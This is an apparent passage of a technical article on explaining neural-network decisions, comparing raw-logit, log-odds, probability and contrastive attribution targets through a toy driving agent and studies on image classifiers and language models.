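For an agent, a more natural reading is that each logit measures how good an action is. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning makes this precise. The agent maximizes its expected future reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The temperature τ, a setting that controls how random the choices are, also sets the size of the bonus. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal policy is then a softmax of Q(s, a)/τ, and the value of the state is

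V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set out the case τ = 1. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and multiplying by τ gives

τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The log-probability of an action thus measures how its value compares with the value of the state. If the driving agent's logits are action values and the temperature is 1, the value of the state is 6.14, and without daylight it would be 3.14. Daylight then adds 3 to the value of every action, so the situation is better for the car whatever it does. The values of braking and of the state both rise by 3, so the log-probability of braking is −0.14 by day and by night.

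Whether the logits are action values depends on how the agent was trained. A deep Q-network fits its outputs to rewards, so the absolute level of an output is a prediction that can be checked against later rewards. Policy-gradient training does not fix the absolute level of the logits. Even if the agent reaches the optimal policy, its logits can equal Q(s, a)/τ plus any function of the state. Many agents trained this way estimate V(s) with a separate output, which is a better place than the logits to look for the value of daylight.

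Language-model agents add a complication. Their training often penalizes departures from a reference policy, usually the model before training. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) show that the optimal policy is then a softmax of scores F(s, a)/τ, where

F(s, a) = Q(s, a) + τ log π_ref(a | s)

and π_ref is the reference policy. An action can score highly because it leads to good outcomes or because the reference model already favoured it. The log-odds between two actions reveal the difference between their scores, but not how much of it comes from value. The common level of the scores remains undetermined: adding a constant to every reward makes the agent better off without changing a single decision.

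To check how closely a real model approaches these optimal scores, Mu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter language model on small web tasks whose optimum they could compute exactly. Since the common level has no effect on behaviour, they subtracted each state's average score before comparing. Training reduced the mean squared error by 69% to 90%, so differences between log-probabilities came to resemble differences in score.

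The resemblance was fragile, however. Reversing the order of an observation's fields left every optimal decision the same, but it changed the model's preferred action in about half of the states and reduced its success rate from 85.0% to 19.2%. Even the differences between an agent's logits reflect value only in conditions close to those it was trained in.

### Utilities and rewards inferred from behaviour

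Economists faced the same ambiguity when they tried to infer people's preferences from their choices. In a discrete choice model, each option has a utility plus a random amount for influences the researcher cannot see, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow the same bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the utilities. This is the multinomial logit model that Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s.

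Suppose a commuter can travel by bus, train or car. If sunshine makes all three journeys more pleasant by the same amount, the commuter's choices stay the same, so data on those choices cannot reveal the effect. Researchers therefore fix the overall level of utility by convention, for instance by setting the utility of one option to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues note that researchers can use knowledge of the setting, but not the choices themselves, to guide this convention.

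Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour over time, and here the ambiguity goes further. Let c be any function of the state and γ the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. Replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s, a]

where s′ is the next state and E denotes the average over where the action might lead. The optimal policy stays the same, and every other reward function that produces this policy has this form. All the action values in a state rise by c(s), which is a common shift. The rewards, however, do not all change by the same amount, because different actions lead to different next states.

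For example, let c be 10 when the car is stationary and 0 when it is moving, and let γ be 0.9. When the car is moving, the new reward for an action that stops it is lower by 9, while the reward for an action that keeps it moving is unchanged. The higher value of being stationary offsets the loss of 9, so the car drives exactly as before. An observer cannot tell from this behaviour whether braking itself is unpleasant for the agent. The observer can infer differences between the long-run values of actions, on a scale set by the temperature, but needs a further assumption to infer differences between their immediate rewards.

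Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the log-probabilities are one of the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour. If the driving agent received log 0.867 ≈ −0.14 for braking in the example scene, and the corresponding log-probability for every other action and scene, its current policy would be optimal and every state would have a value of zero. Daylight would then be worth no more than darkness. A reward function that gives the car a large reward for daylight would fit its behaviour equally well.

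### Facts about the network and reasons for the action

The component shared by all logits can mean something. In a network trained with z-loss, it makes the logits close to log-probabilities. In a good density model, it tracks how common the input is, and in a Q-network, it tracks how good the situation is. The action probabilities are compatible with all three, so finding out which applies requires looking at how the network learned. The shared component doesn't favour braking over swerving in any of these cases. If daylight adds 3 to every logit, that is a fact about the network but not a reason for braking, because a reason for braking has to bear on the difference between braking and another action.

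The same fact can explain a choice made at a different moment. Suppose that the driving agent's logits are action values and that, one step earlier, it had to choose between a tunnel and an open road, leading to scenes that differed only in light. Daylight makes the scene on the open road worth 3 more. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 2.7 to the road's logit and nothing to the tunnel's, which makes the agent about 15 times as likely to take the road as the tunnel, other things being equal. Daylight would then be an excellent explanation of why the car took the road, and it would show up in the difference between the two logits at that step. Once the car is on the road, daylight doesn't explain whether it brakes, swerves or continues, because the daylight is there in every case.

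## Attribution targets that a common shift leaves unchanged

To explain why the car braked, an attribution needs a target that depends only on the differences between the logits. Many targets meet this condition. Daylight contributes zero to all of them, but the contributions of the obstacle and the wet road can differ from one target to another.

### The zero-sum condition

Let T be any differentiable function of the logits z_1, …, z_K. Adding the same number to every logit never changes T exactly when the derivatives of T sum to zero at every list of logits:

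Σ_a ∂T/∂z_a = 0

To prove this, fix a list of logits, add c to each of them, and treat the result as a function of c alone:

h(c) = T(z_1 + c, …, z_K + c)

When c is added to every logit, the chain rule gives the derivative of T with respect to c as the sum of T's partial derivatives at the shifted logits. If common shifts never change T, this derivative is zero at c = 0, so the partial derivatives sum to zero at the original logits. Conversely, if they sum to zero at every list of logits, the derivative is zero for every c, so a common shift leaves T unchanged. A raw logit fails this condition because its derivative is 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to the others, which gives a sum of 1.

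The chain rule also carries the condition over to the input features:

∂T/∂x_i = Σ_a (∂T/∂z_a) × (∂z_a/∂x_i)

The gradient of T is thus a contrast, a weighted sum of the logit gradients whose weights add up to zero. A common shift g(x) adds ∂g/∂x_i to the gradient of every logit, and these added terms cancel in the weighted sum.

If common shifts never change the target T, two agents with the same policy have the same T for every input. Any method that depends only on T as a function of the input therefore gives them the same attribution. This includes integrated gradients and Shapley values, which use T at more than one input. Methods that pass credit back through the layers by special rules may give the two agents different attributions.

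### The weights of five targets

The table gives the derivatives of five common targets, where *a* is the chosen action and *f* is the foil, the alternative we compare *a* with.

| Target | Formula | Weight on a | Weight on another action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise difference | z_a − z_f | 1 | −1 if b is the foil, otherwise 0 |
| Logit minus mean | z_a − (1/K) Σ_b z_b | 1 − 1/K | −1/K |
| Log-probability | log p_a | 1 − p_a | −p_b |
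| Probability | p_a | p_a(1 − p_a) | −p_a p_b |
| One-against-rest log-odds | log(p_a / (1 − p_a)) | 1 | −p_b / (1 − p_a) |

The weights for each target sum to zero because the probabilities of the other actions add up to 1 − p_a. The log-odds can be written as z_a − log Σ_{b≠a} exp(z_b), which gives its weights.

At any one input, the gradients of the last three targets differ only in scale. Multiplying the log-odds weights by 1 − p_a gives the log-probability weights, and multiplying them by p_a(1 − p_a) gives the probability weights. Both factors are positive and the same for every action, so the three gradients point in the same direction and rank the features identically. In the driving scene, the factors are 0.133 for the log-probability and 0.115 for the probability.

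The weights for the first two targets are fixed, so anyone who has already attributed each logit with a linear method can subtract the results. The weights for the other three change with the probabilities. In the log-odds, each alternative is weighted by its share of the probability not assigned to the chosen action. When the chosen action is Brake, Swerve has 0.881 of that remaining probability and Continue has 0.119, so the log-odds is mainly a comparison with Swerve.

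### The driving agent under each target

These are the contributions of the three features when the target concerns braking:

| Target | Obstacle | Wet road | Daylight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Brake minus Swerve | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Brake minus Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Brake minus the mean logit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Log-odds, gradient times input | 0.36 | 1.88 | 0 | 2.24 |
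| Log-odds, integrated gradients | 0.85 | 1.72 | 0 | 2.57 |

The obstacle adds 2 to the logits for both braking and swerving, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But it is the main reason the car brakes instead of continuing. Both results are correct because each compares braking with a different alternative, or foil. The next section discusses how to choose a foil.

The other comparisons combine these two. Subtracting the mean logit weights the alternatives equally. Adding (0, 2) to (3, 1) and dividing by three gives (1, 1). The result therefore depends on which actions are listed, including those the agent would almost never take. The log-odds weights the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, which gives 0.881 × 0 + 0.119 × 3 ≈ 0.36 for the obstacle and 0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × 1 ≈ 1.88 for the wet road.

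These last two contributions add up to 2.24, but the log-odds rises by 2.57, from −0.69 at the baseline to 1.87 in the scene. Gradient times input falls short because the log-odds is not a linear function of the features, although each logit is. Integrated gradients account for the whole rise. Swerve and Continue are equally likely at the baseline, and Swerve becomes the more likely of the two only gradually along the path. Swerve's weight averages 0.717 along the path, so Continue counts for more than it does at the end, which raises the obstacle's contribution from 0.36 to 0.85.

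Removing the obstacle lowers the log-odds by 1.19, much more than the gradient-based estimate. Without the obstacle, Continue replaces Swerve as the main alternative, and a gradient measured with the obstacle present cannot account for that change.

### Weighted contrast in image classifiers

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, reach the log-odds by another route, starting from an image classifier with two classes. If the classifier has a single output y, the probability of the first class is the sigmoid of y, 1 / (1 + exp(−y)). That output is the log-odds, so it has no shared component, and attributing it is unproblematic. If the classifier instead uses two logits and softmax, the difference between the logits is the log-odds, and Wang and Wang prove that gradient descent trains the two versions equivalently. Attributing only one of the two logits therefore treats equivalent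 classifiers differently.

For more than two classes, they compare three ways of subtracting the other classes' attributions from that of the target class:

- *Mean contrast* subtracts their plain average.
- *Max contrast* subtracts the attribution of the highest-scoring other class.
- *Weighted contrast*, their proposal, subtracts an average weighted by a softmax over the other classes' logits.

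In the driving scene, mean contrast gives the obstacle and the wet road 1.5 each, which is K/(K − 1) times what each gets from a comparison with the mean logit. Max contrast compares with Swerve and gives the obstacle 0 and the wet road 2. The softmax weights in weighted contrast equal p_b / (1 − p_a), so for gradients, weighted contrast is exactly the attribution of the log-odds.

Wang and Wang also state that weighted contrast is equivalent to attributing the probability. For gradients and gradient times input, this is true up to the factor p_a(1 − p_a), so one backward pass from the probability replaces computing a separate map for every class.

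Their extension to integrated gradients does not hold in general. It relies on networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) without constant terms, in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero then match gradient times input. Softmax does not have this scaling property, so the match holds for the logits but not for the probabilities.

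The driving agent is a counterexample, even though its logits scale with the input as required. Weighted contrast gives the obstacle 16% of the total. Integrated gradients of the probability give the obstacle 0.19 and the wet road 0.35, a share of 35% for the obstacle. For the log-probability, they give 0.36 and 0.60, a share of 37%, and for the log-odds the share is 33%. The three targets give identical shares at a single input, but their shares differ over a path because each target weights parts of the path differently.

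### What Wang and Wang measured

In their first experiment, Wang and Wang used nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They raised or lowered every pixel slightly, according to the sign of its attribution, and recorded the changes in the target class's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy. Weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy more than the other methods. Larger increases in the logit did not reliably go with larger increases in probability or accuracy.

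This outcome was almost inevitable, because weighted contrast has the same signs as the probability's gradient, and following those signs is the most effective way to raise the probability when changes are small and have a fixed limit per pixel. The experiment still shows that raising a logit and raising a probability are different tasks in real networks.

A second experiment tested heat maps on classes that look alike, including 200 species of birds. Wang and Wang used images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They made Grad-CAM maps, blurred part of each image according to the map, and measured the top class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. In one example, the network assigned a probability of 0.731 to northern fulmar and 0.221 to black-footed albatross. Blurring the pixels that counted against the albatross should have raised its probability.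 When a map of the albatross's logit was used to choose those pixels, the probability fell to 0.013, because the network needed many of them to recognize either bird. When a weighted contrast map was used, it rose to 0.835.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated much of this work with their own code. Their results for Grad-CAM on the bird images closely match the originals:

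| Relative probability of the top class | Logit map | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive pixels kept, Wang and Wang | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Only positive pixels kept, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Only negative pixels kept, Wang and Wang | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Only negative pixels kept, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.271 |

The starting value was about 0.71 in both studies. A good map should raise it when only the supporting pixels remain and lower it when only the opposing pixels remain. Weighted contrast did both more strongly than the logit map. The gap was larger for the second most likely class. In the original study, keeping only the supporting pixels raised that class's relative probability from 0.290 to 0.406 with the logit map and to 0.776 with weighted contrast.

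Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the appearance of the heat maps. Wang and Wang had reported that ordinary logit maps contain much more positive than negative area, but in the new maps the negative area was much larger for every image shown. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe its method in enough detail to check. They also corrected the equations for the nudging experiment and learned from Wang and Wang that the limit per pixel had been 0.003, not the published 0.001.

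They raise a more basic objection to the evidence, that every measure of success relies on the class probability, so a method that differentiates the probability is bound to do well. This is less of a problem for someone who wants to explain a choice, because the probability of that choice is what they want to explain. Still, the experiments show only how much is lost by attributing the logit when one cares about the probability, and cannot show that the probability is the right target.

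### Invariance is not enough

Mean contrast is unaffected by common shifts, yet its heat maps looked almost the same as ordinary logit maps in both studies. Mean contrast also resembled the logit in Eriksson and colleagues' nudging experiment, where both mainly raised the logit, while max contrast and weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy.

If subtracting the average of the other 199 classes barely changes a map, that average must be small. This fits the previous section's estimate that the part shared by all logits tends to shrink as the number of classes grows. The problems with the logit maps in these experiments therefore came mostly from features shared by a few similar classes, such as two seabirds, rather than by all 200. Weighted contrast removes much of this overlap because it concentrates on the likely alternatives.

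A useful target must therefore cancel the common shift and compare the chosen action with likely alternatives. Max contrast does both, but it compares only with the runner-up. Its maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other. Wang and Wang show an image in which a bird's head supported the most likely species but supported the third most likely even more. Weighted contrast revealed this but max contrast did not.

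The advantage also depends on the network being undecided. When Eriksson and colleagues tested images for which the second class had a probability below 0.1, they saw no difference between the two kinds of map. Keeping the positive pixels gave 0.981 with logit maps and 0.979 with weighted contrast, and only the results for the negative pixels still differed, at 0.442 and 0.351. They suggest that the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely classes whose attributions cancel out. An agent with three actions has little room for such cancelling, because its chosen action is compared with only one or two alternatives, however confident it is.

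### Competition for each pixel

Other researchers compare classes after computing the maps, instead of changing the target. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) studies layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a logit backwards through the network by rules that divide it among the units of each layer. The maps for different classes were almost identical, even when the classes were chosen at random. The paper traces this to the fact that only units that were active for the image can receive relevance, and those units are the same whichever class one explains.

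Their remedy subtracts a second map for the opposite concept, such as "not a zebra". In images with both zebras and elephants, the original method highlighted all the animals for either class, while the corrected one separated them. They also covered the most relevant spot according to each method with a patch of average pixel values and measured how much the class's activation fell. For the network VGG16, it fell by 0.371 with the original method and by 0.384 or 0.391 with the two corrected versions. An older method, guided backpropagation, did better than all three, with a fall of 0.448.

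One of the two versions uses all the other classes to represent "not a zebra". The other version flips the signs of the zebra's own last-layer weights without using the other classes, so it cannot cancel what they share with the zebra.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) computes gradient times input for every class, then makes the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel with a positive score for the chosen class keeps that score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a pixel with a negative score keeps it only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels get zero. The rationale is that a pixel that supports the chosen class but supports another class more is evidence for that other class.

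The sanity checks in the title come from work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that many heat maps hardly change when random weights replace a network's trained ones. With competition, the map goes almost blank, as it should. Each of the k classes in a random network is equally likely to win a pixel, so the chosen class loses it with probability 1 − 1/k.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, identify the use of logits as a main cause of unspecific heat maps and propose a softer competition between classes. Their first version, *Now you see me!*, describes a method that computes a map for each class in a chosen set, applies softmax across the classes at every pixel, and multiplies a class's map by that class's share, dropping pixels where the share barely exceeds chance. In the final version, the method improved 18 attribution methods on 7 architectures, in some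 cases by a factor of two.

Much of the evidence comes from a game in which four images form a grid and a good map for one class should stay within that class's quarter. A uniform map would score 0.25. In the first version, the score on the network ResNet-50 rose from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation, from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.42 to 0.58 for integrated gradients. Gains on a vision transformer were smaller.

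Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that every image in the grid can influence the logit, which raises some doubt about what the game measures. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, features of one dog can affect the score for the other breed. The game penalizes a map that highlights both dogs, even though that map may describe the logit accurately.

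Walter and colleagues also ran a test that looks more directly at what drives a prediction. They add pixels back to an image in order of importance and track the model's response. The gains on this test were slight. Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.73 to 0.74 on ResNet-50 and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 on the vision transformer. The competition clearly produces tidier maps, but there is much weaker evidence that it finds the pixels responsible for the prediction.

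Neither form of competition fully protects attributions against common shifts, because the competition determines which features remain but their values still come from the raw logit. In the driving agent, applying the steps of Walter and colleagues directly to the contributions removes daylight, which gives each action an equal share, and leaves 1 for the obstacle and 1 for the wet road. In the modified agent, which has the same policy, the wet road contributes 6, 4 and 5 to the three logits. Brake still receives almost the whole share, but the method now multiplies that share by 6, so the wet road's attribution is 6. Gupta and Arora's rule also gives the wet road 1 in the original agent and 6 in the modified one. Their published algorithm counts ties as wins, so daylight would keep its full score of 3.

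*CASE* (2025) is a more recent method in this line, which brings competition between class logits into class activation mapping.

### A separate score for each class

Oh and Noh, who showed how common shifts distort class activation maps, solve the problem by changing the network instead of the target. They copy its final layers, replace the copy's softmax with a sigmoid for each class, and train only the copy. This trains each output as a separate yes-or-no classifier for its class. The original softmax branch still makes the prediction, and the copy is used to produce the heat map.

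A shift added to all the sigmoid outputs would change their values and increase the training loss, so training fixes the level of each score. To test the maps, Oh and Noh kept only the highlighted parts of an image and measured how far the score for the predicted class fell. On photographs of cars, the average drop for Grad-CAM with the network VGG-16 decreased from 56.1% to 10.0%, but the drop for plain class activation mapping with the same network and photographs worsened from 31.5% to 43.6%. In locating objects in ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM improved from 37.0% to 44.7% with VGG-16 but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% with ResNet-50.

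A deeper limitation of the approach for explaining a choice is that the model did not use the new outputs to choose. These outputs also score each class separately, so a feature can count fully towards several classes at once. In a driving agent with sigmoid outputs, an obstacle could count strongly towards "braking is appropriate" and equally towards "swerving is appropriate". Both could be true without explaining why the car did one and not the other.

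### The case for raw logits

Wang and Wang conclude that the choice between logit maps and probability maps should depend on the purpose. They find logit maps better for locating the object and probability maps better for showing what separates the classes. They also warn against judging a map by how well it traces the object, since a network may rely on something else in the picture.

Convenience is another reason for explaining logits. Classifiers written in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually output logits, and the loss function applies softmax. As Wang and Wang note, common attribution tools therefore explain logits by default.

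Better evidence comes from networks in which researchers know what caused the prediction. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) trains networks with a backdoor, so that a small pattern in the image (the trigger) makes the network predict a class chosen by the attacker. A good attribution map of that prediction should highlight the trigger. The benchmark measures how much of the trigger lies among the highest-ranked pixels. It also replaces those pixels with those from the clean image and checks whether the attack still works.

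The best target depended on the method. Grad-CAM and its relatives usually stopped the attack more often when applied to probabilities, while integrated gradients and similar methods did better with logits. Results for plain gradients varied. Both plain and integrated gradients located the trigger better with logits. The difference between the targets narrowed as the number of classes grew, which suggests that the choice matters most for networks with few outputs, including those of many agents.

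These findings count in favour of logits, because here the location is also the cause. But a trigger favours one class over all the others, so it raises both that class's logit and its lead over every other logit. A shared feature would count against a logit map only if it outranked the trigger. The benchmark thus shows that logits can reveal a strong cause that, like the wet road but unlike daylight, is specific to one class.

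Yang and colleagues also tested Wang and Wang's contrastive target. With integrated gradients and similar methods, it did about as well as the logits, whereas probabilities had done worse. Since the contrastive target also compares classes, the shape of softmax seems a more likely reason for the probabilities' worse results than the comparison itself.

Work on language models offers similar practical support. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* attributes the raw logit of one word but measures success by probability. One reading comprehension test kept only the highest-ranked input words and blanked out the rest. The paper's method scored 92.5 for preserving the probability of the correct answer, compared with 79.5 for integrated gradients and 52.4 for a random ranking. Attributing a raw logit can evidently pick out words that matter to the probability. The test compares methods but not targets,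 so it doesn't show whether a contrast would have done better.

### Vanishing gradients

The most common technical argument for attributing to logits is that softmax passes back almost no credit when a network is confident. Walter and colleagues give this as the usual reason for avoiding probabilities.

Suppose training triples every weight of the driving agent, so that the logits become 18, 12 and 6 and the probability of braking rises from 0.867 to 0.998. The wet road's effect on each logit triples, but its contribution to the probability, computed with gradient times input, falls from 0.22 to 0.015. This makes it look as if the wet road has almost stopped mattering.

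Within a single scene, this shrinkage is harmless in principle because it scales every feature's attribution by the same factor, which preserves the ranking. It makes comparisons between scenes misleading, because features seem to matter less whenever the agent gives one action a probability near 1. It also affects integrated gradients of the probability, which come mostly from the part of the path where the probability is changing.

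Rounding can make logits drift during training, but it can cause a larger error here. Once the chosen logit is far enough ahead, the chosen action's weight rounds to exactly zero, while the other actions keep their tiny negative weights. The weights no longer sum to zero, so the computed attribution includes the shared component again. Daylight could then reappear if the map is rescaled to make it visible. The log-probability has the same problem.

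The pairwise difference and the log-odds avoid this problem without a return to raw logits. In the difference, the two logits always have weights of 1 and −1, and in the log-odds, the chosen action's logit always has a weight of 1. Tripling the agent's weights raises the wet road's contribution from 2 to 6 in the difference between Brake and Swerve, and from 1.88 to 5.99 in the log-odds, a stronger effect that the probability hides. Calculating the log-odds from a probability rounded to 1 means dividing by zero, but calculating it as z_a − log Σ_{b≠a} exp(z_b) works at any level of confidence.

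## Why this action rather than one alternative

The pairwise difference, z_a − z_f, compares the chosen action with one other action. Many philosophers have argued that people want a comparison of this kind whenever they ask why something happened.

### Fact and foil

Someone who asks why the car braked usually has another action in mind, such as swerving or carrying on. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil, terms it takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Miller reports that most authors in the field think every why-question has a foil, even when the speaker leaves it unstated. Khalifa, who defends this view, counts Bas van Fraassen, Eric Barnes and Lipton among the philosophers who have advocated or used it.

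Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. For example, on a dry road, the car would have been as likely to swerve as to brake. A contrastive explanation describes what separates two actions on the actual input.

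### The difference condition

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton says that to explain why the fact happened rather than the foil, we should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. This is the difference condition. One of his examples comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who chose to go to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis had good friends at both places, so although friendship was one of his reasons for going to Monash, it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. An invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford didn't send one too.

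The difference between the two actions' logits expresses this condition as a number, because a feature that supports both actions equally gets zero. When the driving agent brakes rather than swerves, the obstacle and daylight support both actions, like Lewis's friends, while the wet road favors braking, like the invitation.

Lipton admitted that the condition is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients, only one of whom fell ill. It is harder to apply to a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer. An agent's choice is similar, with one scene and one action. But the network computes a score for the foil as well as the fact, so anyone with access to the network can inspect both scores. Lipton also left open what to do when some differences favor the fact and others favor the foil. With logits, one adds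 up their contributions. When Swerve is compared with Continue, for example, the obstacle contributes 3 and the wet road −1, so Swerve is ahead by 2.

The match is not perfect, because subtracting logits removes a shared reason only when a single feature supplies it to both actions. Suppose both universities invite Lewis, and each invitation adds 2 to the score of the university that sent it. The Monash invitation contributes 2 to the difference, and the Oxford invitation contributes −2. By Lipton's condition, the Monash invitation no longer explains the choice, but it still contributes 2. An agent that can swerve left or right would raise the same problem if it had separate features for a clear lane on each side. When two features play matching roles, the reader has to notice that they cancel.

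### Two objections

The obstacle contributes zero when Brake is compared with Swerve. This looks wrong at first, because an explanation of braking seems to need the obstacle. Removing it cuts the odds that the car brakes or swerves rather than continues from about 62 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

The obstacle contributes zero when the foil is swerving because braking is 7.4 times as likely as swerving with or without it. The obstacle does explain why the car took evasive action at all, and it contributes 3 when the foil is Continue. Hilton (1991) describes the same pattern in everyday explanation. The war between the United States and Japan was necessary for the decision to drop the atomic bomb, but it does not explain why the decision went one way if the scenario being compared also includes the war. Hilton calls the background of such shared conditions the causal field. A reader who sees the zero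 without the foil may wrongly conclude that the car ignores obstacles.

The other objection is that some why-questions have no foil, a view Miller attributes to the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. They think that people who are merely curious about a fact want the unbroken chain of causes that led to it, and that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. They may well be right about explanation in general, but the objection matters less for an agent with a fixed list of actions, because choosing an action means selecting it over the others on the list. Someone who wants the whole chain of causes is asking how the network works, and a single attribution would not answer that question.

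Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish contrasts between properties from those between objects and between times. "Why did the car brake now, when it didn't a moment ago?" is a contrast between times. Subtracting logits alone does not express this contrast, but one can express it by taking the earlier scene as the baseline and attributing the change in z_a − z_f since then.

### Pairs add up

For any three actions a, g and f,

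z_a − z_f = (z_a − z_g) + (z_g − z_f)

A linear attribution method carries this over to every feature:

| | Obstacle | Wet road | Daylight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake against Swerve | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Swerve against Continue | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Brake against Continue** | **3** | **1** | **0** | **4** |

The last row is the sum of the two above it, so explanations with different foils cannot contradict each other, even if they look different. Additivity also saves work, because for an agent with ten actions, the nine pairs that include the chosen action determine the other 36.

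Methods that report only the size of an effect lose this property. Without the minus sign in the middle row, the wet road's entries in the first two rows add up to 3, but its entry in the last row is still 1.

### Tests on language models

A language model chooses one word from tens of thousands, which makes the foil especially important. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it supports "crying" and "walking" too. The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

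Yin and Neubig adapted three methods by replacing the output for one word with the difference between the outputs for two. They did this for the size of the gradient, for gradient times input, and for erasure, which blanks out one input word at a time and records the change. Contrastive erasure gives word i the score

[q_t(x) − q_t(x without i)] − [q_f(x) − q_f(x without i)]

where q_t and q_f are the model's outputs, such as logits, for the predicted word and the foil.

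They tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word "teenagers" determines which sentence is grammatical, so a good explanation should rank it highly. They wrote rules to find the decisive word for 12 kinds of sentence and computed the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first decisive word. A score of 1 means that a decisive word always came first.

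| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Random scores would have given 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo. The contrastive version did better in every comparison on this measure, though several margins were small. On another measure, the total score given to the decisive words, contrastive gradient times input did worse than the ordinary version on GPT-2. The contrastive advantage mostly grew with the distance between the decisive word and the prediction. It was unclear in sentences where GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the model's mistakes.

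Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, with 4,000 guesses in all. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Gradient times input raised this to 64.0%, and its contrastive version to 65.6%. Erasure raised it to 63.1%, and contrastive erasure to 64.6%. The students called contrastive erasure explanations useful 64.9% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary erasure, although their accuracy was only slightly higher. The task also favoured contrastive explanations, since the students had to choose between the same two words that the explanation compared.

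Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, developed ALTI-Logit, which starts from direct logit attribution and splits what each layer adds to a logit among the positions in the text. By the later layers, each position contains a mixture of several input words, so the method also estimates each word's share. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's content and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The contrastive version subtracts each input word's contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the predicted word's logit.

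On similar grammatical tests, ALTI-Logit ranked the decisive words higher than contrastive gradients and erasure did, particularly when those words were far from the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of Yin and Neubig's sentence types because the rules did not capture all the evidence. In "Many people have", for example, the model could infer the plural from "many" as easily as from "people". All such tests have this weakness, because they check whether an explanation picks the word a grammarian would pick, and the model may have used a different one.

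### Differences of probabilities

Subtracting probabilities instead of logits looks like a harmless variation, but it fails to isolate the pair. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, ran into this problem with models that translate speech. An English speaker who says "I was curious" gives no grammatical sign of gender, but an Italian translation has to use either "curioso" or "curiosa". Conti and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the sound led the model to one form rather than the other. They masked random parts of the recording and compared two scores, where p̃ is a probability after masking:

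difference score = (p_t − p̃_t) − (p_f − p̃_f)

relative score = p_t / (p_t + p_f) − p̃_t / (p̃_t + p̃_f)

If the model strongly prefers the predicted word, p_f is tiny and the difference score is almost the same as the score for the predicted word alone. On translations into French, heat maps from the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary ones, compared with 0.33 for the relative score.

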